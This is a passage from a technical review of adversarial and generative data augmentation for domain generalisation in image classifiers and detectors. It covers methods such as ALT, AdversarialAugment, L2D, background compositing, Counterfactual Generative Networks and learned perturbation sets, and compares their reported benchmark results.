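Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is high for speckled images and low for smooth ones, so subtracting it discourages the adversary from adding noise.

Step 5 trains the classifier to make similar predictions for all three versions of an image. Let $p_0$, $p_r$ and $p_g$ be its class probabilities for the original, the random edit and the adversary's image. Then

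$$\bar p = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(p_0 + w\,p_r + (2-w)\,p_g\big)$$

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,p_0) + w\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,p_r) + (2-w)\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,p_g)$$

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(\theta;(G_\omega(x),y)\big) + \lambda\,L_{\text{KL}}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree. Gokhale and colleagues set $w=1$, which weights the random edit and the adversary equally, and $\lambda=0.75$. Suppose there are two classes, and the classifier gives the right one a probability of 0.9 on the original and the random edit but only 0.3 on the adversary's image. The average of these probabilities is 0.7, the three divergences add up to about 0.65, and the cross-entropy on the adversary's image is 1.20. The total loss is $0.25\times1.20+0.75\times0.65\approx0.79$, most of which comes from the disagreement between versions of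 the image.

The label term is still essential. Without it, a classifier can be perfectly consistent by giving every image the same answer. When Gokhale and colleagues removed the term by setting $\lambda=1$, accuracy on digits fell to chance.

### What keeps the images recognisable

ALT limits the adversary by giving it few steps, a low learning rate and the smoothness penalty. Unlike ADA, it does not penalise distance from the original image. Its search starts from a random network, so ten small steps keep the result close to that network's initial output, which may already look very different from the photograph.

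The network's design also limits what it can change. Each layer widens the patch of input that an output pixel depends on by two pixels, so with five layers the patch is 11 pixels wide. In a PACS picture 224 pixels wide, such a network can change a horse's colour and texture, but it cannot move the horse's legs or put the horse on a beach. The same weights also apply to all 32 images, so the adversary cannot learn a separate transformation for each.

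ALT does not test whether an altered image still shows its class. Gokhale and colleagues expect the smoothness penalty to stop the adversary from erasing the content, but a blank grey square has a total variation of zero, so the penalty is lower for it than for any recognisable picture. The small number of steps probably prevents this erasure. Losing the content would directly harm the classifier, because the label term uses only the adversary's image.

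### Results on three benchmarks

Gokhale and colleagues trained on one domain at a time and tested on the others. They used a ResNet-18 for PACS, the larger ResNet-50 for Office-Home and a small convolutional network for digits. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training method | PACS | Office-Home | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.3 | 56.0 | 53.5 |
| ADA | 58.7 | – | 54.6 |
| AugMix | 59.6 | 58.4 | 54.6 |
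| Random convolutions | 60.3 | 55.0 | 72.9 |
| Random convolutions and AugMix | 61.7 | 53.9 | – |
| ALT, adversary alone | 63.6 | 58.8 | 72.5 |
| ALT with random convolutions | 64.2 | 59.4 | 73.9 |
| ALT with AugMix | 64.7 | 59.5 | 74.4 |

The adversary alone outperforms every earlier method on PACS and Office-Home, and combining it with AugMix adds about one point. The Office-Home result is especially encouraging because Gokhale and colleagues reused their PACS settings without tuning. On digits, AugMix alone is barely better than ERM, so nearly all of the improvement in the last row comes from the adversary.

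The row that combines random convolutions with AugMix is a useful control because it uses ALT's consistency loss but replaces the adversary with another random edit. ALT still scores about 3 points higher on PACS and more than 5 points higher on Office-Home, so its advantage does not come only from showing the classifier more versions of each image.

### How much the search adds

Gokhale and colleagues point out that with zero adversarial steps, $G$ is a stack of random convolutions. Subtracting the score of ordinary random convolutions from that of the adversary alone gives a rough estimate of what the adversarial search adds: 3.3 points on PACS, 3.8 on Office-Home and −0.4 on digits. The estimate is rough because ordinary random convolutions use a single layer and a different training loss. A proper control without feedback would run ALT with no adversarial steps on all three benchmarks,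 but Gokhale and colleagues varied the number of steps only on digits. There, about 20 steps worked best, and every setting they tried between 5 and 25 beat the best earlier method.

The averages hide large differences between individual tests:

| Source and target | ERM | Random convolutions | ALT, adversary alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art to photo | 95.2 | 87.3 | 94.9 |
| Cartoon to art | 65.7 | 57.1 | 68.9 |
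| Cartoon to photo | 83.6 | 73.7 | 84.6 |
| Photo to sketch | 29.1 | 50.5 | 50.8 |
| Sketch to art | 28.0 | 52.2 | 39.7 |
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 58.9 | 87.8 | 74.3 |
| MNIST to USPS | 79.3 | 83.4 | 95.0 |

Most of ALT's gain over random convolutions on PACS comes from avoiding drops in accuracy. The first three rows account for more than three quarters of the net difference across all twelve tests. In each, random convolutions reduced accuracy well below ERM's, and ALT brought it roughly back to that level. On the much harder shift from photos to sketches, both methods raised accuracy by more than 20 points, and the adversarial search made no real difference. ALT may simply preserve more of the colours that help the classifier, and its different loss function could explain that as well as the search could.

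Random convolutions are clearly better from sketches to art and from MNIST to MNIST-M. In both cases the source is black and white and the target has rich colour and texture. An adversary that starts from bare lines may raise the loss more easily by weakening the lines than by adding rich colours. But this doesn't fully explain the results, because ALT combined with random convolutions scored only 40.1 and 76.9 on these tests, even though its classifier received randomly filtered images throughout training. Those images enter the loss only through the consistency term, which may be too weak a signal.

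The near-tie on digits depends on which test sets are averaged. Without USPS, random convolutions would lead by 4.4 points, and without MNIST-M, the adversary would lead by 3.9.

On Office-Home, random convolutions are a weak baseline because they score below ERM. The adversary beats AugMix by only 0.3 points overall. It leads by 2.0 to 5.3 points when the target is clip art but trails in seven of the other nine tests. New colours and textures probably help with clip art because it has flat colours and plain backgrounds, and they help less when both domains are photographs.

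The number of layers in the adversary has little effect on accuracy. Gokhale and colleagues tried between two and six, and average accuracy varied by 1.4 points on digits, 1.0 on PACS and 0.4 on Office-Home. With two layers, each output pixel depends on a patch only five pixels wide, so most of the benefit must come from changes to colour and very fine texture.

### Starting from a network that copies the image

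Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, also search over a network's weights, but they start from a network that already reproduces images well. They call the method AdversarialAugment, or AdA, which is easy to confuse with the older ADA. If $c_\phi$ is the pretrained network and $\delta_i$ is the change to the weights $\phi_i$ of layer $i$, the adversary solves

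$$\max_{\delta}\;\ell\big(\theta;(c_{\phi+\delta}(x),y)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_i\frac{\|\delta_i\|_2}{\|\phi_i\|_2}\le\nu.$$

Calian and colleagues found that $\nu=0.015$ works well on small photographs. This setting limits the change in each layer to 1.5% of the layer's overall size. The method finds a separate $\delta$ for each image, using ten steps on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. The unchanged network nearly copies its input, so a small $\delta$ usually changes the picture only modestly.

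To catch the exceptions, a final check measures structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of two images. If the score is too low, the method blends the altered image with the original until the score is acceptable. This is a stronger safeguard than anything in ALT, though it measures resemblance and doesn't test whether the altered image still belongs to its original class.

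Calian and colleagues also made a rare attempt to measure coverage. They searched for the weight changes that best reproduced each of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C from clean photographs. EDSR, a super-resolution network, came close for most of them, with an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1, but did worse on brightness and snow. The test may overstate coverage because it only discouraged large weight changes, which training forbids.

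Their main score is mean corruption error, for which lower is better. On ImageNet-C, the ImageNet version of the test, they scale it by the errors of an older network, so the two columns are not comparable.

| Training method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.4 | 82.4 |
| AdA | 15.5 | 75.0 |
| AugMix | 12.3 | 77.1 |
| DeepAugment | 11.9 | 73.0 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 8.0 | 70.1 |
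| All three | 7.8 | 62.9 |

DeepAugment is close to a no-feedback control for AdA. It passes images through EDSR and a compression network, both of which AdA also uses, and applies random, hand-designed distortions inside the networks. DeepAugment alone does better than AdA alone on both benchmarks. A fairer control would draw $\delta$ at random from the range that AdA searches, since DeepAugment's distortions can be much larger. The search seems most useful as an addition to random edits. Adding it to the best random combination lowers error by 7.2 points on ImageNet-C, but by only 0.2 on CIFAR-10-C.

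The choice of network can matter more than the search. The CIFAR-10 figures for AdA use EDSR, which keeps fine detail. With the compression network, the corruption error was 29.2, almost the same as after ordinary training, and accuracy on clean photographs fell from 91.2% to 75.2%. Calian and colleagues suspect that this network blurs such small images too much.

On ImageNet, AdA alone raised accuracy on artistic renditions of the classes from 18.0% to 24.4%. On a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, it lowered accuracy from 63.0% to 61.3%, about the same drop as on the standard test set.

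### Searching for difference instead of error

*Learning to Diversify for Single Domain Generalization* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method called L2D. L2D trains the generator to make the features of the new image, $z^+$, contain as little information as possible about the features of the original, $z$, instead of training it to raise the classifier's loss.

The generator combines several random filters, six in the main sensitivity tests. Each one converts the image into intermediate values, shifts and rescales them, and converts them back into an image. The filters get new random weights at every iteration, and only the shifts and scales are learned. To train them, Wang and colleagues minimise an estimate of the mutual information between the two sets of features:

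$$\hat I(z;z^+) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\log q(z_i^+\mid z_i)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log q(z_j^+\mid z_i)\Big]$$

Here $q$ is a small network that predicts the features of an altered image from those of an original. The estimate is high if $q$ predicts an image's own altered version much better than it predicts the altered versions of other images, and zero if it does no better.

Pursued without limit, this goal would erase an image's class along with everything else. Wang and colleagues therefore add a penalty that grows when the average features of a class's original and altered images differ too much. This helps preserve the class overall but doesn't ensure that each altered image still belongs to it. The classifier meanwhile trains on both versions with the original label, and another loss term pulls together the features of images from the same class.

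On digits, L2D averaged 74.5%, nearly identical to ALT with AugMix. The two methods use different classifiers, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that training the generator on the classifier's loss works better than training it on dissimilarity.

L2D also has a cleaner ablation than ALT's. Wang and colleagues trained an AlexNet, an older image network, on the photographs in PACS and tested it on the other three domains. Without any generated images, average accuracy was 45.4%. Random filters without the learned shifts and scales raised it by 8.1 points to 53.5%, and the full method added another 1.7 points to reach 55.2%. The learned part raised accuracy on sketches by 5.2 points and on cartoons by 2.1, but lowered it on art paintings by 2.2.

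In another version, Wang and colleagues kept the learned parts but dropped the mutual-information goal, and accuracy was 53.6%. Accuracy fell more, to 51.1%, when they removed the term that pulls each class together. How the classifier learned from the images affected accuracy more here than how the generator chose them.

### Later comparisons

Training on several domains reduces the advantage of a specialised generator. In a 2025 comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained on three PACS domains and tested on the fourth. L2D averaged 84.3% and ADA 83.0%, a gap of 1.3 points. Wang and colleagues had found a gap of 4.4 points when training only on photographs, though with a weaker network.

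In *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, Cho and Chunara (2025) challenge random edits more directly. They argue that these edits underperform because very different versions of an image pull the classifier's weights in opposite directions, making it forget what it has just learned. To illustrate, they trained a network on rotated MNIST digits and then retrained it on digits at another angle. Accuracy on the first set stayed at 98.5% when the angles differed by 10 degrees but dropped to 25.2% when they differed by 90 degrees.

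Their remedy changes the classifier's weights rather than the images. At regular intervals, they take the 80% of weights that have changed most and average them with their values in a copy saved earlier. They applied this to training with RandAugment, a standard recipe of random edits, and compared average accuracy on five benchmarks, including Terra Incognita, which contains the camera-trap photographs that Beery and colleagues collected.

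| Training method | PACS | Digits | Office-Home | VLCS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.4 | 49.3 | 53.9 | 76.9 | 20.6 |
| L2D | 55.2 | 74.5 | 54.0 | 72.9 | 23.6 |
| Random edits | 49.5 | 71.8 | 50.0 | 72.4 | 23.2 |
| Random edits with weight averaging | 58.4 | 78.9 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 26.1 |

L2D beats plain random edits on every benchmark, but by only 0.4 points on VLCS and Terra Incognita, where all the domains are photographs. On VLCS, it scores 4 points below ERM. With weight averaging, random edits beat L2D on every benchmark.

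The comparison does not settle whether the search is worthwhile, because Cho and Chunara did not try weight averaging with L2D, which might have gained as much from it. They also chose the 80% figure from a grid search for which they report accuracy on the target domains, so their results may be somewhat inflated. But the comparison does show that a change to training that takes little extra compute can help more than a learned generator.

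Improved random filters also outperform L2D. Xu and colleagues' 2026 PAPT++ comparison lists L2D at 65.2% on PACS and P-RC, a 2023 extension of random convolutions without an adversary, at 68.9%. Methods built on text-to-image models score higher still. L2D and P-RC are almost level when the source is art or cartoons, but P-RC leads by 4.8 points when it is photographs and by 9.2 when it is sketches. ALT's adversary also trailed random convolutions by an average of 4.1 points with sketches as the source, so learned filters may be generally weaker when the source has little colour.

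Neither the PAPT++ comparison on PACS nor Cho and Chunara's tables include ALT or AdA. Adding ALT's published PACS scores to the PAPT++ table would be misleading, because ERM averages 49.3% in that table and 54.3% in Gokhale and colleagues' experiments.

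## Replacing backgrounds and textures while keeping the object

Small networks that filter a whole picture can change its colours and textures but not its setting. Other generators separate the object from its surroundings and redraw only one of them. These can make much larger changes, because the label should stay correct as long as the unchanged part still shows the class.

### What the mask protects

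A mask $m$ is a grid the size of the image, with a value of 1 at each pixel of the object, 0 at each pixel of the background, and often something in between along the edges. If $x$ is the original image and $b$ is a generated background, the composite image is

$$x' = m\odot x + (1-m)\odot b,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The adversary wants to change $b$ so that the classifier's loss $\ell$ rises. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches the background is

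$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = (1-m)\odot\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x'}.$$

Where the mask is 1, this gradient is zero. Changing a cow's head might raise the loss a lot, but the generator gets no signal to change it and could not do so anyway. At an edge pixel with a mask value of 0.7, 30% of the gradient gets through. If the mask wrongly gives the cow's legs a value of 0, the generator can change them freely.

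Swapping $m$ and $1-m$ gives a generator that changes the object's colours and texture but leaves the background unchanged. The classifier then has to rely on the object's shape to predict the label.

### Backgrounds trained against the classifier

In 2020, Cruz and Cardoso, in *Training Convolutional Neural Networks to be Background Invariant*, tested the simplest version of this idea on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Nobody had drawn masks for these images, so a second network learned them:

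1. Train the classifier on the original images.
2. Train a mask network so that the classifier still recognises an image after multiplication by the mask. A penalty applies when the mask covers more than 20% of the picture, which discourages it from including the background.
3. Train the classifier and a background generator against each other on composites.

In the last stage, with $\theta$ for the classifier's weights and $\omega$ for the generator's, the objective is

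$$\min_\theta\max_\omega\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\theta;(m\odot x+(1-m)\odot b_\omega,\;y)\big) - \max(\bar b_\omega-0.5,\,0)\Big].$$

Here $\bar b_\omega$ is the average brightness of the generated backgrounds. The last term keeps the generator from making backgrounds so white that a white digit disappears into them. Cruz and Cardoso print a plus sign before this term, but a penalty on the generator needs a minus. The generator receives only random numbers as input, so it cannot tailor a background to a particular digit.

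The test images had six scripted backgrounds, including stripes, circles and random pixels. On MNIST, average accuracy was 31.2% after ordinary training, 34.5% with an earlier method that crops the image around the object, and 85.5% with adversarial backgrounds. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 26.7%, 30.7% and 59.8%.

The gain came with a large loss of accuracy on unchanged images. In a separate test, probably on Fashion-MNIST, the ordinary classifier scored 90.1% with the original plain background, while the adversarially trained one scored 70.7%. With one background pixel in a hundred switched on, the ordinary classifier dropped to 33.3% and the adversarially trained one stayed at 70.1%. Some of the loss on unchanged images may come from the objective, which includes only composites.

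Cruz and Cardoso also replaced the trained generator with random noise, and average accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell to 10.0%. They conclude that noise does not prepare a classifier for more intricate patterns. But guessing among ten classes would also give 10.0%, and ordinary training gave 26.7%, so training on noise may have failed. A better no-feedback control would use varied patterns, or the same generator with random weights.

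Their motivation was a drone that inspects power-line insulators, which are much easier to photograph indoors than outdoors. Cruz, Prates and colleagues later applied the method to that problem in *Background Invariance by Adversarial Learning*. They trained on photographs from a laboratory, tested on photographs from outside it, and report an improvement of over 20%. This real shift suits the method well because the object stays the same and mainly its surroundings change.

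### Choosing where to paste the object

A compositing system can also take both the object and the background from real photographs and use the adversary only to combine them. In *Learning to Generate Synthetic Data via Compositing* (2019), Tripathi, Chandra and colleagues trained a "synthesiser" network that takes a cut-out object and a background and outputs six numbers, which set the object's rotation, shear, horizontal and vertical position, and horizontal and vertical scale. The synthesiser cannot change the object's colours or paint anything new, so its ambiguity set consists of placements.

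Three networks train together. The synthesiser $S$ tries to raise the loss $L_T$ of the target network $T$, which is the classifier or detector that the designers want to improve. As in a GAN, $S$ also tries to fool a discriminator $D$:

$$\max_S\min_T L_T \;+\; \min_S\max_D\Big(\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log D(r)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\log(1-D(x'))\big]\Big),$$

where $r$ is a real photograph and $x'$ is a composite. The discriminator's job is to rule out placements that would hardly ever occur, such as a person floating in the sky.

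Pasting leaves faint marks along the edge of the cut-out. If these marks appear only around objects, the target network can learn to detect the marks instead of the objects. Tripathi and colleagues therefore put the same marks where there is no object. They take the outline of a random object, copy a patch of that shape from one background, and blend it into another. The network then can't tell from a pasted edge whether an object is present.

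Their digit experiment tests the value of feedback unusually well because it includes randomly transformed images as a control. AffNIST consists of MNIST digits with random rotations, shears, shifts and changes of size, and the synthesiser could choose only from the same range of transformations. A classifier trained on MNIST alone scored 17% on AffNIST's test set. With about 5,000 extra images, accuracy rose to about 40% if the transformations were random and about 80% if the synthesiser chose them. Reaching 90% took 25,000 random images or 12,000 chosen ones. The search therefore reduced the number of images needed, but random sampling eventually reached the same accuracy. The coverage gap between the synthesiser's transformations and those in the test set was also close to zero by design, which rarely happens with a real shift.

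The other experiments involved object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object and names it. Average precision (AP) summarises how many objects the detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by their combined area. Mean average precision (mAP) is AP averaged over classes.

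On the people in Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, AP rose from 78.9 to 79.5 at a required overlap of 0.5, and from 29.5 to 32.2 at 0.8. Two earlier cut-and-paste methods, using the same cut-outs and backgrounds, lowered AP at both thresholds. One of them places objects at random, so choosing the placement clearly mattered here. The discriminator mattered less, since the scores without it were 79.6 and 32.0. Adding pasting marks to the backgrounds raised AP at the 0.8 threshold by 0.5 points.

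On kitchen scenes containing 11 grocery products, the full system raised mAP from 86.3 to 89.8, but random pasting alone reached 88.8. Random variety therefore accounts for about 2.5 of the 3.5 points gained. Neither detection test was designed to measure performance under a shift in conditions, so both mainly show that hard composites can improve ordinary accuracy.

### Repainting the object

Shetty, Fritz and Schiele, in *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation* (2020), keep the scene and the object's pose and let the adversary change the object's appearance. Their target was YOLOv3, a fast object detector. Editing one object works as follows:

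1. Remove the object from the photograph and fill the hole with a separate network.
2. Encode the object's shape as a map of its parts, and its appearance as a list of numbers for each part.
3. Choose several other objects of the same class as templates, and encode their appearance in the same way.
4. Blend the templates' appearances, and adjust the blend for ten steps to raise the detector's loss.
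5. Draw the object with its old shape and new appearance, and paste it back.

The appearance of part $k$ is restricted to a weighted average of the $n$ templates:

$$v_k = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_k^j\,v_k^j,\qquad \alpha_k^j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_k^j=1.$$

The search can therefore mix a bird's head from other birds' heads and its body from other birds' bodies, but it cannot give either part a pattern far from anything in the class. It also cannot add fine pixel noise, because it controls only the weights $\alpha$.

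On 37,000 edited pictures from the COCO photo collection, the detector's mAP fell from 81.2 to 62.4 when the search changed one object's appearance. It fell to 59.5 when the search could also change the object's position and size, and to 46.5 with two objects edited this way. The starting score is high because these pictures came from the detector's own training set.

Shetty and colleagues then asked people whether the labels were still right, a check that most work on adversarial generators omits. Three observers judged each of 250 real and 250 edited objects. The majority accepted the label for 99% of the real objects and 93% of those with an edited appearance. Observers also rated the edited objects as much less typical of their class. Most of the detector's extra errors are therefore real mistakes on odd-looking objects, although the search introduces some wrong labels.

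Shetty and colleagues fine-tuned the detector's last two layers on real and edited COCO images. The table gives mAP on COCO, VOC, and UnRel, a set of real photographs of objects in unusual situations.

| Training images | COCO | VOC | UnRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 46.2 | 66.9 | 38.8 |
| Appearance search without the template limit | 45.8 | 65.3 | 37.9 |
| Appearance search with the limit | 46.6 | 67.0 | 39.6 |
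| Objects swapped for others of similar shape (PSIS) | 46.7 | 67.5 | 39.8 |
| Appearance and position of two objects, four rounds | 47.1 | 67.7 | 40.8 |
| AutoAugment (edits to the whole image) | 47.0 | 67.6 | 40.4 |
| AutoAugment and two edited objects | 47.8 | 68.1 | 41.5 |

Removing the template limit made the detector worse than one trained on real images alone, a clear case of an ambiguity set that is too wide. With the limit, a single round did slightly worse than PSIS, an earlier method that swaps objects without using the detector. Four rounds against the updated detector did better, by up to 1.0 point. Adding the search to AutoAugment also helped, but these gains are all small compared with the 20-point failures that the same search can produce.

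The gain was even smaller on street scenes, where a detector fine-tuned on photographs from American cities improved from 34.7 to 35.1 on photographs from Chinese cities. This gain still required changing the objective. Because there were only ten well-separated classes, the search could make the detector confuse one class with another only by painting implausible objects. Shetty and colleagues got better results by rewarding the search only for making the detector miss an object.

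### Recombining parts at random

Sauer and Geiger's 2021 method, Counterfactual Generative Networks (CGN), generates shape, texture and background separately and combines them at random, without using the classifier. One resulting picture might show a mushroom-shaped object with a barrel's texture in front of a grey whale.

For ImageNet, all three generators start as copies of BigGAN, a GAN already trained to draw the dataset's 1,000 classes. Sauer and Geiger retrain each copy for one job:

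- The shape generator produces a mask. U2-Net, a network that picks out the most prominent object in a picture, extracts it from BigGAN's image. Extra loss terms push each mask value towards 0 or 1 and keep the object between 10% and 90% of the picture.
- The texture generator fills the whole frame with the object's surface. Its target is a grid of 36 small patches from the places where the mask is most certain of the object.
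- The background generator learns to lower U2-Net's estimate that any prominent object is present, so the object shrinks and finally disappears.

The composite is $m\odot t+(1-m)\odot b$, where $m$ is the object's mask, $t$ is its texture and $b$ is the background. During training, all three generators receive the same label and random numbers, and their composite has to match the image that an unchanged BigGAN makes from the same inputs. After training, each generator gets its own label, which allows $1{,}000^3$, or a billion, combinations of classes.

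The classifier is a ResNet-50 with three output layers, which predict the labels used to generate an image's shape, texture and background, respectively. Half of each training batch is generated and half is real. On real images, the classifier averages its three outputs.

The method works well on digits whose colours or textures predict the label in training but not in testing. In the hardest version, it raised accuracy from 10.1% to 85.7%. Adding images from an ordinary GAN, which reproduces the original pairings of digits with colours or textures, gave only 10.4%. The improvement therefore depended on combining digits with new colours or textures, which the generator did without searching for high-loss images.

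On ImageNet, ordinary accuracy fell by about two points, from 76.1% to 74.0%. To test reliance on backgrounds, Sauer and Geiger used nine broad ImageNet classes and pasted each object onto a background from its own class or from a random class. The "background gap" is the difference in accuracy between the two cases.

| Training images | Original pictures | Background from same class | Random background | Background gap |
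|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.6 | 86.2 | 78.9 | 7.3 |
| ImageNet and CGN | 94.2 | 83.4 | 80.1 | 3.3 |
| Real objects on random backgrounds | 73.3 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 0.2 |

CGN more than halved the gap, but only 1.2 points of the reduction came from higher accuracy on random backgrounds. The other 2.8 points came from lower accuracy when the background was helpful. The last row has almost no gap, but also the lowest accuracy on all three kinds of picture. A small background gap is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has become better at recognising objects.

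Two teams tried to replicate the work with a small subset of ImageNet. Bagad, Hilders and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of “Counterfactual Generative Networks”*, found that the main claims largely held, with a background gap of 4.9 points. But their CGN classifier did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on three other robustness tests, including one on sketches, where it scored 11.8% against 24.1%. Fine-tuning on so few photographs may be the cause, since accuracy on ordinary pictures also fell, from 75.6% to 56.8%.

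The second team, Ankit, Ambekar and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Counterfactual Generative Networks*, matched the digit results using the generators that Sauer and Geiger had released. When they trained the generators themselves, accuracy on coloured digits was 69.0% instead of 95.1%. On their ImageNet subset, adding CGN images cut test accuracy from 73.1% to 11.4%. Their background test results were all below 20%, too low to support much of a conclusion about robustness.

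### Where masking fails

All these methods assume the mask is right, and mask quality can matter as much as the search. When Cruz and Cardoso replaced their learned masks with accurate ones, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST rose from 59.8% to 72.8%. In Tripathi and colleagues' VOC tests, about 10% of the images had outlines that disagreed with their boxes. Discarding these raised AP at the stricter threshold by 1.1 points, more than any other single change. Bagad and colleagues found that some of CGN's digit masks collapsed into a black disc with a white border during training, and that classifiers did worse when this happened more often.

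Learning the mask from the classifier can also preserve the wrong part of the image. Cruz and Cardoso's mask network keeps whatever the classifier needs to get the label right. If the classifier recognises cows by the grass, the mask may keep the grass and let the background generator replace the cow. Tests on plain digits cannot reveal this problem. A segmentation network trained on other data, or outlines drawn by people, would avoid it.

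Cut-out edges are a more obvious problem for detectors than for classifiers, because they show that an object is present but not which object it is. A classifier could still rely on these edges to separate the object from its surroundings, and real photographs don't have them. It could also use the edges to identify the class if the masks are consistently rougher for some classes than for others.

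An object can become unrecognisable even when its mask is accurate. If a digit is pure white and the generator makes every background pixel white, the composite is a blank white square, although the mask has preserved every pixel of the digit. Cruz and Cardoso's brightness limit rules out this extreme case, but the generator could still surround the digit's strokes with white. Shetty and colleagues found the reverse problem, in which frisbees and fire hydrants took on the colours of the scene behind them.

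The generator may also draw a second object. The composite formula allows it to put an 8 beside a 3, which easily raises the loss on an image labelled "3". The label is then ambiguous, and training on it teaches the classifier to ignore a clearly drawn 8. CGN's background generator partly protects against this because it learns to remove prominent objects, though traces such as a dog's snout sometimes remain. The risk is greater with generators that can draw a convincing animal, including the diffusion models researchers now use to fill in backgrounds. Moving an object causes a related problem when it covers another object whose label is kept.

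Some ImageNet classes, such as valleys and cliff dwellings, have no separate object to preserve. Ankit and colleagues found that CGN's pictures of cliff dwellings could lack any visible subject. Sauer and Geiger acknowledge that their approach fails in scenes with several objects and in medical images, where foreground and background are hard to tell apart. The background can also be legitimate evidence. If a camera trap catches only a blurred shape at night, the habitat may be the best clue to the species, and a classifier trained to ignore habitats won't use it.

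## Generators that learn from data how images vary

Weather, lighting and camera faults change a whole picture, so separating the object from its background does not help much with them. Nobody can write a formula that turns a photograph of a sunny street into one of the same street in snow, but a generator can learn the change from examples. The recipe has two stages. Engineers first train a generator $G(x,z)$ on images with and without the variation. The image $x$ supplies the scene, and a short list of numbers $z$, called the latent code, determines how the scene changes. They then freeze $G$ and train the classifier on the codes that raise its loss most:

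$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|z\|\le\epsilon}\; \ell\big(\theta;(G(x,z),\,y)\big)\Big]$$

This is the worst-case objective with the latent code as the control and a fixed radius $\epsilon$ instead of a penalty. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, call the images that $G$ can make from $x$ within that radius a perturbation set. The examples used to train $G$ need no class labels, so they can be cheaper to collect than ordinary training images.

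### Learning from before-and-after pairs

Wong and Kolter train on pairs, each consisting of an original image $x$ and an altered version $\tilde x$ of the same scene. Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder. Its decoder receives the original image as well as the code, so the code only has to describe the alteration. Three networks train together:

- The encoder sees both images and outputs the mean and spread of the codes that describe this alteration.
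- The prior network sees only the original and predicts the mean $\mu(x)$ and spread $\sigma(x)$ of the codes for its likely alterations.
- The decoder takes the original and a code, and draws the altered image.

With $q$ for the encoder's distribution and $p$ for those of the other two networks, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x,\tilde x)}\big[\log p(\tilde x\mid z,x)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,\tilde x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big).$$

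The first term rewards accurate drawings of the altered image. The second keeps the encoder's codes close to those that the prior network expects, which matters because the encoder is not used to make new images. The designer instead chooses a vector $u$ and sets

$$z = u\cdot\sigma(x)+\mu(x),\qquad \|u\|_2\le\epsilon.$$

Multiplying by $\sigma(x)$ lets the code move furthest in the directions where real alterations vary most. Wong and Kolter encode held-out pairs and choose the smallest $\epsilon$ for which the ball contains all their mean codes. The adversary then adjusts $u$ in steps that increase the classifier's loss, moving $u$ back to the edge of the ball whenever a step takes it outside.

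Wong and Kolter prove that the set of images defined by a well-trained generator of this kind contains a close approximation of each real alteration, which makes it suitable for worst-case training. They also prove that images generated from random codes resemble the real alterations on average, so the generator can be used for ordinary data augmentation too. The guarantee for random codes is weaker, by a factor that can grow exponentially as the outputs of the encoder and prior network differ more.

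Neither result guarantees that every image in the set is realistic. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with an error that is zero everywhere except for a narrow spike of height $a$ and width $2/a^2$. The area under the spike is $1/a$, so as $a$ grows, the average error approaches zero while the maximum grows without limit. Random sampling would almost never hit such a spike, but an adversary searching for high loss might find it, so the proof gives the weakest guarantee for the images that adversarial training is most likely to use.

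### Corruptions and lighting

For their main test, Wong and Kolter used 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C at the highest strength, leaving out the three kinds of noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The unseen corruptions are Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation. The last two columns show accuracy when an adversary searches the learned set for the worst image within the given radius. Half of the real corruptions lie within a radius of 3.9 and three quarters within 10.2.

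| Training method | Clean | 12 corruptions | 3 unseen corruptions | Worst case, radius 3.9 | Worst case, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| AugMix | 92.0 | 68.8 | 82.9 | 34.4 | 16.8 |
| The corrupted images themselves | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Generator, random codes | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Generator, adversarial codes | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

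Training with the generator worked better than training on the corrupted images it had learned from, even when the test used those same 12 corruptions. This may be because the generator can produce blends and intermediate strengths that the dataset lacks. The random-codes row is a control without feedback, and it nearly matches the adversarial row in the first three columns. The search helped substantially only when the test also used a search, adding 12.2 points at the larger radius.

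The lighting experiment used about a thousand indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The network had to label each pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. Training under one fixed light gave 37.2% accuracy on scenes under varied lighting. Adversarial codes raised this to 41.7% and random codes to 41.5%, but training directly on the photographs with varied lighting gave 45.2%. The adversarially trained network was ahead only when tested on the worst lighting found by a search. Its lead over direct training grew from 1.4 points at the smallest search radius to 8.3 over the whole learned set, where it scored 35.4% against 27.1%. For a designer who has labelled photographs of the variation and cares about average accuracy, this result suggests training on them directly.

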